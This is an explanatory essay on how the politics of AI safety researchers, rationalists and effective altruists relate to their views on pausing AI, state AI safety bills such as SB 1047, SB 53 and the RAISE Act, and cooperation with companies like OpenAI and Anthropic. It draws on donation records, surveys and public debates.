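Donations can be a poor guide to a donor's politics, because some people give to gain access to politicians. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, made three federal donations before 2026, all to Democrats, starting with $35 for Bernie Sanders in 2016. In April 2026, his wife began giving to Republicans, making more than half a dozen maximum-size donations. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon and trying to repair its relations with the White House. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, suspects that the shift was a matter of convenience, though the couple may simply have changed their minds.

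AnthroPAC, a political action committee that Anthropic's employees fund, gave 55 percent of its contributions to Republicans and 45 percent to Democrats, according to a Politico reporter quoted in The Western Journal. This split is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff lean right.

The records also leave out a good deal:

- Donors below the $200 threshold don't appear by name, and people who give nothing don't appear at all.
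- Foreign citizens without a green card can't legally give, and AI companies employ many of them.
- Some political nonprofits don't have to name their donors.
- State campaigns report separately. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to candidates and committees in Massachusetts while its legislature was considering AI safety rules, according to Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*.
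- Employers can be wrong. Transformer found $17,500 listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024.

Even a perfect record of donations would cover only an unusual group of workers. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Pho and Waldron that these donors have strong opinions, money to spare and probably secure jobs. Six people account for about four-fifths of the $5.29 million in donations on Transformer's Anthropic page. The records are good evidence that some well-paid safety researchers will spend heavily on candidates who favor regulation, but weak evidence of what their colleagues believe.

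### Do politics predict support for a pause?

More than 60 percent of the researchers in the 2024 survey agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development." AE Studio then tried to predict each person's answer from their personality, values and moral scores. It used a random forest, a method that builds many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. The results were better than chance, and the person's score on liberty was the most useful predictor.

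This result is the closest thing to a direct link between researchers' politics and their policy opinions, but the link is loose. The company ranked traits by how much they helped the prediction, which doesn't show whether each trait predicted more or less support. Its remark that the result "makes a good deal of sense" implies that people who valued liberty more were less keen on a pause, as one would expect. The model also used moral scores instead of political labels, so it can't show whether a self-described libertarian would answer differently from a progressive with the same score. With only about 125 people and dozens of possible predictors, the ranking might change in another sample.

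The statement also combines two questions. A reader pointed out that someone could want to slow AI development dramatically and still oppose a pause. AE Studio replied that it only wanted to know whether researchers found the current pace acceptable. That is reasonable, but it makes the answers less useful for policy. Nor does the statement specify who would impose the pause. A libertarian could support companies slowing down by agreement but object to a government forcing them to. AE Studio suggested asking researchers about a government-enforced pause next.

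The researchers valued liberty more than effective altruists did, but most of them still supported slowing down, so valuing liberty highly doesn't rule out supporting a pause. Experience may matter as much as values. The respondent from AI Safety Camp analyzed the data and found that about 55 percent of researchers who had published a paper supported a pause, compared with about 75 percent of those who hadn't. Published researchers may know more about the subject, or they may have more friends and job prospects at the companies that would have to stop.

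A better test would compare people who think AI is equally dangerous but have different politics. Otherwise, a link between politics and support for a pause might only mean that one political group is more worried about AI. The test would also include far more people on the right. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey might provide them. Scott Alexander published the answers of about 5,500 respondents for anyone to analyze, and if these respondents resemble the previous year's, well over a thousand are in the right half of his political scale.

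Alexander removed some answers before publishing the file, including "some political questions that people might get in trouble for answering honestly." He didn't list them, but they are probably the ones that best distinguish people with extreme or unpopular views, so anyone using the file could underestimate how strongly politics predicts opinions on AI. He offers to share more with people who explain why they need it. Most of his readers don't work in AI safety, so even the complete data would show how politics and AI opinions are related in the community the field recruits from, not in the field itself.

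The EA Survey collects political labels and opinions about AI risk from the same people, so a similar comparison is possible. An analyst would need to control for how involved each person is in EA, because the most involved people rate AI risk higher and may also have different politics.

### Why a one-sided group shows so little correlation

A good survey of the field could find almost no correlation between politics and opinions on AI even if politics matters a great deal. This can happen when nearly everyone in a group has similar politics, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

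Suppose that 70 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives support a federal agency to license advanced AI. Suppose also that this is equally true of the general public and of a community in which only 2 percent are conservative. (These numbers are invented, and everyone is either liberal or conservative to keep things simple.)

| | Liberals in favor | Conservatives in favor | Everyone in favor | Correlation |
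|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 350 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 55% | 0.30 |
| Community | 343 of 490 | 4 of 10 | 69% | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0 means that knowing someone's politics doesn't help to predict their answer, and 1 means that it predicts the answer perfectly. The gap between liberals and conservatives is 30 points in both groups, but the correlation in the community is less than a third of the public's because almost all of the community's members are liberals, so almost all of its disagreements are between liberals. A survey of 125 members would include two or three conservatives and couldn't distinguish a correlation of 0.09 from zero. But in this example, the community is 14 points more favorable to the agency than the public is, entirely because a larger share of its members are liberals.

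Even if politics and policy views are only weakly correlated within the field, the field might want different policies if it had more conservatives. Politics also may not explain any gap in opinion between the field and the public, because researchers also differ from the public in how much they know about AI and how much they fear it.

National polls that split opinion on AI by ideology can help separate these explanations, because they include plenty of conservatives. If liberals in the field give the same answers as liberals in the polls, politics could account for the field's position. If 90 percent of liberal researchers want the agency and only 70 percent of other liberals do, something besides politics must explain the 20-point gap. This comparison works less well for conservatives, because the few who join a field devoted to the dangers of AI are probably much more worried about it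 than most conservatives are.

Restriction of range is a much smaller problem when comparing liberals with libertarians, because the rationalist community has many of both. The same problem may help explain AE Studio's result. Nearly all the researchers it surveyed scored low on traditionalism, so that score could hardly predict anything, while their scores on liberty varied widely.

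## How did liberal and libertarian leanings affect the field's attitude to regulation?

For most of its history, AI safety was a technical field that paid little attention to government. Distrust of politics, strongest among rationalists, probably helped keep it that way. But since 2022 most of the field has come to support regulation, including many people who oppose it in other industries. Surveys show no matching change in members' politics. Their political leanings seem to affect which rules they prefer more than whether they want any.

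### A habit of avoiding politics

In February 2007, Yudkowsky published *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay that rationalists still cite when an argument turns political. He thought evolution had made people bad at political reasoning. Among early humans, being on the wrong side of a dispute could cost someone their allies or their life, so people evolved to defend their own side. Even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work may back every argument for their party and attack every argument for the other. Yudkowsky advised writers making a point about reasoning to avoid examples from current politics and, if they needed a political example, to use a historical one such as Louis XVI.

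One of the bad examples Yudkowsky gave came from AI research. A standard logic problem states that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, and asks whether Richard Nixon, who was both, is a pacifist. Yudkowsky suspected that its author just wanted to take a dig at Republicans, and wondered whether the problem would make them feel unwelcome in AI courses.

Yudkowsky's essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" is about how to hold a discussion and makes no case against government. Yudkowsky wrote that he wasn't telling people to be apolitical, and added in a footnote that he was neither a Republican nor a Democrat. Some readers took a broader lesson from LessWrong. In *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*, one commenter credits the community's dismissive attitude to politics with helping to change their mind. Gene Healy, a libertarian columnist outside the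 community, used the essay's title phrase to argue that politics makes people worse, as a LessWrong user noted in *EY “Politics is the Mind Killer” sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*. In *Long-dreaded politics post*, the computer scientist Aaronson describes Yudkowsky as seeing an American general election as a meaningless popularity contest, though Aaronson himself found the choice between the parties easy.

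Another LessWrong commenter thought the norm made little sense for people who wanted to build a benevolent superintelligence, because such a machine would reduce the income and status of every politician. To make it act on humanity's values, its designers would also have to decide how to weigh one person's values against another's, which is much like choosing a voting system.

The norm of avoiding political topics could have discouraged policy work even among people who had nothing against government. People who followed it for years would have had little practice with those topics and made few friends who worked on them. The effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

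### Early doubts about government

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, did consider how governments might respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly human abilities across most kinds of thinking. *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that MIRI asked a researcher, Jonah Sinick, to study how policymakers had handled comparable events in the past. MIRI wanted to know how much effort to put into AI risk, since competent governments would leave less for others to do.

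Sinick didn't find a good comparison. The risk to infrastructure from geomagnetic storms was far too small to resemble the risk from AGI, and the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar. He looked very briefly at cyberwarfare, ozone-depleting chemicals and the Cuban missile crisis, but thought he would need to study them more before offering even initial thoughts. MIRI evidently treated government competence as an open question, and it went on to spend most of its effort on the mathematics of aligning AI.

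Nearly ten years later, Grace (2022), a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that her colleagues had barely considered asking anyone to stop building dangerous AI. She thought they had a double standard, because they had spent some fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but called it unrealistic to persuade people not to build a bad one, since so many people would have to cooperate. She stressed that she knew only her own part of the field.

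Grace collected ten arguments against slowing down, three of them from an earlier post by Scott Alexander:

- American restraint would hand the lead to less careful countries.
- Worldwide coordination is too hard.
- Campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends at AI companies, whose goodwill the field needs.
- A delay would only postpone death by a few years.
- Too few people could ever be convinced of the risk.
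- Nobody wants to go without powerful AI forever.
- Fast progress now may be safer than a sudden jump later.
- The specific ways of slowing down, such as refusing jobs at AI companies, cost more than they gain.
- Advanced AI would reduce other threats to humanity.
- Regulators don't understand advanced AI and would regulate it badly.

Only the last of these is about the competence of regulators, and none is about liberty, taxes or property. Several others rest on pessimism about getting large groups to cooperate, which fits a distrust of politics but doesn't require one. Grace also suspected that people had motives they were less willing to defend: they disliked being on the same side as Luddites, they hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying, and the phrase "slow down AI" made them think of sabotage.

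Grace replied that societies slow down valuable technologies all the time. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear power, human cloning and genetically modified food have all advanced more slowly than they could have. Libertarians often use cases like these to show the harm regulators do. Grace used them as evidence that slowing a technology is possible, whether or not each slowdown was wise.

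Many of her proposals also don't require new laws. Researchers could agree to stop certain experiments, funders could move their money to safer work, and companies could set conditions for pausing. One reader who had hesitated over an early draft later called the essay "very" influential and recalled a large shift toward slowing AI around the time it appeared.

### The pause letter and licensing

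In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. It also called for new regulators, audits and legal liability for harm. Signatories included Elon Musk, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy* puts the total at more than 30,000.

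Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Others in the field thought a pause would do harm. Alexander's *Pause for Thought* summarized a week-long debate about it on the EA Forum that September.

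Proposals for licensing soon followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included licensing by an independent body. The Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group with roots in AI safety, drafted a federal licensing bill in 2024 but shut down the next year for lack of money. Congress passed none of these proposals.

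People in the field still disagreed about whether it had done too little or too much on policy. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Common answers included "historically ignoring policy" and campaigning for an unhelpful pause. Many also hoped sensible regulation would help prevent disaster. The interviewer chose people partly for their diversity of opinion but could not get an interview with anyone from MIRI, so the sample probably has too few supporters of a complete halt.

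### Three state bills

With no federal law, the field's supporters turned to the states. The table shows California's SB 1047 as the legislature passed it and New York's RAISE Act in its current, amended form.

| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | Governor signed it in September 2025 | Governor signed it in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
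| Who had the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Other main duties | Be able to shut the model down; withhold it if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable; hire outside auditors | Publish a report with each new model; protect whistleblowers | Give information to a new state oversight office |
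| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 1047 defined catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, co-sponsored it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, as did Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic asked for amendments. Wiener then dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic later wrote that the bill's benefits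 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set the rules, and two former OpenAI safety researchers publicly criticized the company for this.

Some supporters of SB 1047 usually want less regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger, founded a group that campaigns to repeal the Jones Act, an American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports. He read SB 1047 closely, supported it, and defended it against claims that it would cripple the industry. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, criticized the bill. He took advanced AI seriously but thought the bill regulated a technology nobody yet understood.

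Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the bill because it covered only the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialized ones could be just as dangerous, and that the bill's rules didn't depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then asked a group of academics for recommendations, which influenced SB 53.

SB 53 is much closer to a disclosure law. Companies have to tell the public how they handle catastrophic risk, but the state doesn't judge whether their models are safe enough to release. Wiener wrote this bill too, and AI safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project supported it. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Ball, who had criticized SB 1047, credited SB 53's drafters with restraint.

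Lawmakers narrowed Alex Bores's RAISE Act in a similar way. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Bengio and Hinton supported it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that it was too broad. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support.

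Most of the people who backed SB 53 had also backed the stronger SB 1047, and they settled for a milder law because the governor had vetoed the earlier bill. The field's libertarian leanings didn't cause this compromise, though its market-friendly members may have made it easier to accept.

### Why market-friendly members make an exception for AI

Many effective altruists favor the policies that economists favor. One member's account of the movement's politics lists carbon taxes instead of bans on gasoline cars, and looser zoning instead of rules that force developers to build affordable homes. People with these views usually accept government action when a trade harms someone who never agreed to it, which economists call an externality. Pollution is the standard example. AI fits this pattern because a company and its customers benefit from a dangerous model while everyone else shares the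 risk.

Libertarians often prefer lawsuits to regulators for dealing with such harm. If a factory poisons a river, its owners must compensate the people downstream, so they have a reason to be careful. This doesn't work if the harm kills everyone, since nobody would be left to sue, or if the damage exceeds what the owners can pay. To use invented numbers, suppose a company worth $200 billion plans to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $200 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. If removing the risk cost $3 billion, the company would lose money by doing so, even though the public would benefit by many times that amount.

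Safety rules that apply before release are one way to fix this problem, and changing the damages courts can award is another. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the large risk while they still can. Matthew Barnett, one of the EA Forum's strongest opponents of slowing AI, has said he would support liability rules of this kind once AI agents improve significantly. Someone can therefore accept that AI is an exception and still want to rely mainly on courts.

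The case for a slowdown also has to show that waiting reduces the risk. The basic reason, according to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety research takes time, and would even if AI systems did most of it. Whether a delay is worthwhile then depends on what else could go wrong in the meantime. Denkenberger (2025) compares the two risks in a comment under *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*. If AI built now has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and everything else adds 0.1 percent a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of other risk. The delay is then worth it if the extra decade of work would bring the risk from AI below 9 percent.

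Supporters also argue that the rules cost little. Alexander has estimated that safety regulation adds at most 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training a model, according to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. That may be true of disclosure laws like SB 53, but it would not be true of a pause, where the main loss would be the benefits of the AI that nobody builds.

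### The libertarian reply

Libertarians can accept that AI creates an externality and still doubt that government would reduce it. Industries often gain influence over their regulators, which economists call capture. A license costs a large company little compared with its revenue but can keep a small competitor out, so critics were suspicious when Altman asked the Senate for licensing. The state laws partly address this objection by putting their main duties only on the largest developers, though those developers can also afford lobbyists.

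Regulators can also make mistakes, and they have reasons to be too cautious. An agency gets blamed if it approves a product that kills people, but few people notice those who die because it delayed a vaccine. At an EA conference in Boston, one speaker asked AI safety advocates to learn from environmentalists, who in his view had made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. American nuclear plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", and he argued that this open-ended standard had made cheap nuclear energy impossible. He feared that badly designed AI rules could similarly hinder safety techniques.

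One contributor to the EA Forum's debate week predicted that a pause in AI development would force safety researchers to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, so they might learn little about later ones. A pause could also make progress more sudden when it ended, leaving a few AI systems far ahead of the rest, and could push research underground or into countries with looser rules. The contributor thought that advocates of a pause should carry the burden of proof, since governments don't pause most new technologies.

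The third worry is that emergency controls may never end. Denkenberger could support a pause if AI began to advance much faster, but he also feared that it might become permanent. One voter in his poll considered anything stricter than a ban on training above a certain size "authoritarian", but thought stricter measures might still be right. In the discussion of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, someone asked how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause. The reply was that a company has the same trouble knowing whether it is safe to continue.

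That reply is fair about the evidence, but it leaves out how each mistake would affect institutions. A worldwide pause would require governments to monitor chips and data centers, and officials might be reluctant to give up that power even after the danger had passed. Extinction, however, would be permanent, unlike a bad law that a legislature can repeal. How people weigh these risks depends mostly on how likely they think extinction is. The concern about government power applies much less to SB 53, which gives the state little power to stop AI development.

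### What effective altruists say about a pause

Denkenberger's August 2025 poll is the most direct evidence of what effective altruists think about slowing AI. He had seen critics accuse them both of wanting to accelerate AI and of wanting to stop it, so he asked EA Forum users to place themselves on a 21-step scale from subsidizing superintelligence everywhere to never building AGI. SB 1047 was the ninth step, only two steps stricter than no regulation, although the bill's opponents considered it a serious threat to the industry.

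| Position | Share of 39 votes |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 21% |
| Some other regulation | 31% |
| Neutral | 5% |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US laboratory | 5% |

About 60 percent of the 39 voters wanted AI development to stop, either now or under some condition. With so few voters, chance alone could move that figure by 15 points in either direction. A commenter on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* raised a more serious objection, that nobody from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism or 80,000 Hours had voted, and neither had any large donor. The people who decide what the movement funds could have quite different views.

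About 30 people answered Denkenberger's matching poll on LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, agreeing or disagreeing with each position separately. The most popular position was to pause now if the whole world did so. Support for a pause by one country was near zero, and most voters strongly opposed never building AGI. The voters seem to want a pause to work and to think that a country acting alone would only fall behind. Their answers don't look libertarian, since a global pause would need far more government than a national one.

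The American public seems to feel much the same way. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of 1,509 adults favored a temporary pause on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulation was in place, and 16 percent opposed it. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but effective altruists don't need unusual politics to support a pause.

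If the AI safety field resembles the American public, party politics may divide it more over licensing than over a pause in AI research. In a 2023 poll of American adults, 70 percent favored a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and Democrats favored it more than other respondents did. Support for a pause did not vary with political identity.

### Other explanations

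The field's early focus on technical work also has simpler explanations than distrust of politics. In 2007, and even in 2013, no AI system was close to being dangerous. Mathematicians could at least start on the theory, but legislators had no advanced AI to regulate. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave officials an actual system to examine. GPT-4 followed four months later, and many people in the field concluded that they had less time than they had thought.

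The field's politics hardly changed, so shorter AGI timelines better explain when it turned to policy. But researchers can support strong measures without expecting AGI very soon. In AE Studio's survey, most alignment researchers supported a pause or a dramatic slowdown, though most did not expect AGI within five years.

The same researchers generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed, which suggests another reason for the turn. If technical work won't be ready in time, the remaining option is to gain more time. A commenter on *Our current big stupid* dates the pessimism of MIRI's leaders to 2016, when the AI program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and says that it deepened in 2019, when their research agenda collapsed. If this is right, MIRI's leaders lost much of their hope years before they campaigned for a halt, so something else must have held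 them back in the meantime, possibly distrust of politics.

Lack of access to government is another explanation. Before 2023, few officials had heard of AI safety, and an advocate who warned of human extinction risked being dismissed as a crank. That year, governments held hearings and summits on AI and set up AI institutes, and the field quickly supplied people for them. This is what one would expect if lack of access had been the main obstacle. MIRI also said that its status as a charity limited its ability to influence policy directly, but it had been a charity all along, so this can't explain why it changed course.

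Some people also worried that warning governments about AI would make them want to build it. A president who learned that AGI could decide the balance of power might start a crash program to get it first. This fear gave even people who did not oppose regulation a reason to keep quiet, though it weakened considerably after ChatGPT drew the world's attention to AI. Its influence is hard to test because people who avoid a subject they consider dangerous to discuss leave few records of doing so.

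Whatever they thought of government, people in AI safety may also have hesitated to call for laws against the work of friends who developed AI. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compares AI safety to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties.

Effective altruists include far fewer libertarians than rationalists do, and they began serious policy work well before MIRI did, which gives some support to the idea that distrust of politics mattered. Researchers at Oxford set up a center on AI governance in 2018, and Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to start a technology policy center at Georgetown University. But effective altruists also had more money and better academic connections, so politics may not be the reason. Either way, only part of the field neglected policy in its early years.

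Later events are harder to reconcile with a libertarian influence. Yudkowsky, who had started out among the libertarian Extropians, asked for more state power than almost anyone else in the field because he had come to believe that everyone would die without it. If distrust of government had decided people's views on AI, rationalists should have been more reluctant than effective altruists to give governments new powers.

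## Why has much of the field cooperated with AI companies?

Since 2017, effective altruists have funded AI companies, sat on their boards, gone to work for them and helped to start one. Most of them believed that someone would build advanced AI anyway and that they could do more about its risks from inside the companies. Comfort with markets probably made cooperating easier, but it doesn't explain who cooperated, because some of the harshest critics of AI companies come from the rationalist community, which has a much larger share of libertarians than EA does.

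### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. It mainly wanted a partnership. Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and good basic research.

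Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding OpenAI in *OpenAI General Support* (2017). It thought a few organizations outside universities and government, most clearly OpenAI and DeepMind, were trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society and employed many of the best researchers. If such AI arrived within 20 years, it thought, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. A funder with close ties to OpenAI could help make safety research respectable, get to know top researchers and have a say if policy decisions came suddenly.

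None of this requires a fondness for markets. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, and the same argument would have worked for a government laboratory.

Hoffman (2017) calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI didn't much need the money and was really getting an endorsement from people known to care about safety. Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, an eighth as much in October 2017, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

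It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. People who replied to the EA Forum question *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* credited Karnofsky with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but conceded that a director's influence is hard to prove. One person recalled that Sam Altman was happy to have Open Philanthropy involved but wouldn't have minded if it had refused. If so, the grant did not create OpenAI, and Hoffman was probably right that money wasn't the point.

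Even the full board had less power over OpenAI than it appeared to. In late 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the nonprofit board fired Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and he returned and replaced the board.

### Anthropic and the "race to the top"

In 2021, seven senior OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, reportedly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, were major early investors in Anthropic. According to Justen, their stake is worth more than $500 million, and they reportedly moved it into a separate nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

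Anthropic's founders planned to make other companies safer by example. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and attracts good recruits because of it, its rivals have a reason to copy the practice. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested after a few people do. He also concedes that Anthropic has more influence when it leads the industry, and that leading makes everyone go faster.

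Anthropic's main attempt to start such a race was its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The company set thresholds in advance, such as a model's ability to help people make biological weapons. If a model crossed one, Anthropic would have to put stricter safeguards against misuse and theft in place or pause development.

Rivals did copy the idea. In its own assessment, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done the same, and California and New York now require the largest developers to publish something similar. But writing a framework demands little of a company, so the imitation is weaker evidence of how many would have paused.

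### Advice to join the companies

The career service 80,000 Hours has encouraged some of its readers to work at AI companies. Its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) recommends jobs in safety research, information security and some kinds of governance. It warns readers against most other jobs, including making models more capable, sales and communications, unless they are confident that the company is a force for good. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress toward transformative AI.

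80,000 Hours is not convinced by some applicants' argument that taking a harmful job does no extra harm if someone else would take it anyway. A company that makes an offer presumably thinks the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and harmful work does more harm when it is done better. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people.

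This position is more cautious than "join and change the company from within". 80,000 Hours advises readers not to take a job mainly to influence a company's culture, although Karnofsky's board seat had a similar purpose.

### Partners or opponents?

People who are comfortable with markets often see a company as a group of people with mixed motives, and think competition, reputation and good colleagues can lead them to behave better. If they also trust experts, they may be content to let the company's own scientists draft its safety rules. Much of the left starts instead from the conflict between a company's interests and the public's, so a safety team looks to them like a way for the company to avoid outside control.

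The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, takes the second view in *Artificial Power* (2025), which describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech." Justen also finds a difference in temperament, in that the left-leaning coalition against AI despises the products, while a typical AI safety advocate likes technology and enjoys riding in a driverless taxi.

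Amodei's appeal to Adam Smith fits the political explanation very well, but one would expect a chief executive who has to justify competing to say the same thing whatever his politics. The funder's reasons in 2017 were about which organizations would matter, and they are better evidence of why outsiders chose to cooperate.

### The quarrel with AI ethics scholars

AI ethics scholars study harms that AI already causes, such as racial bias in facial recognition. Some of them think the safety field's closeness to companies has made things worse. The best known is Timnit Gebru, who researched AI bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020. She argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that EA was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

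The history partly supports her view. In 2010, Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel at a party, and within weeks Thiel gave them their first major investment. According to Justen, Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI five years later to prevent one of those founders, Demis Hassabis, from creating an "AGI dictatorship". Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over safety. People who worried about AI thus helped start three of the leading companies, and each new company gave the others more reason to hurry.

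In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a much broader critique. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Cosmists hope that humanity will spread through space and merge with its machines.) Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build it. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to stop trying to build an all-knowing machine and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols.

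Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, traces the idea of existential risk to the same origins. Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. When he coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, he was concerned with threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman. The next year he argued that colonizing space would be so valuable that reducing such threats should be the top moral priority.

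Rationalists trace their own history to the Extropians, so the link to transhumanism is real. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Someone can reject everything Bostrom wrote about space colonies and still worry that a machine could kill people who are alive today. The charge of inherited prejudice also requires evidence about what members believe now, which the movement's history can't provide.

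The TESCREAL label is too broad to explain cooperation with AI companies. It covers effective altruists who buy malaria nets, engineers who want AGI as soon as possible, and Yudkowsky, who wants governments to prevent it. Gebru and Torres also think that companies should stop trying to build AGI, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Anthropic on that question.

Their point about accountability is stronger because it doesn't depend on their argument about eugenics. A company can win trust by talking about safety and still keep all the important decisions for itself. People in the safety field make the same complaint about Anthropic.

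Effective altruists and the ethics camp disagree about technology and large companies, and a person's place on a left-right scale is a poor guide to their views on either. Most effective altruists place themselves left of center, and Justen describes the ethics camp as part of a left-leaning coalition too.

### The people who refused

MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI reject the strategy of influencing AI companies from inside. All three want governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. PauseAI organizes protests, some outside AI companies' offices, and ControlAI lobbies legislators for a ban.

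*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, argues against joining an AI company. It says that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much, even if they resist the pressure to conform. A researcher who did make an important discovery might have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. The leading companies spend most of their resources on making AI more powerful, and nobody knows at what point it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

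Another objection to the race to the top comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own safety practices are still woefully inadequate. If he is right, the company draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence while offering only modest improvements in safety.

The existence of this camp is the best evidence against the political explanation. If ease with markets led people to cooperate with AI companies, rationalists should have been more willing to cooperate than effective altruists, who lean further left and include a smaller share of libertarians. But MIRI, which came out of the rationalist community, wants governments to shut down the AI race, while the network around Open Philanthropy, which came out of effective altruism, supported OpenAI and invested in Anthropic.

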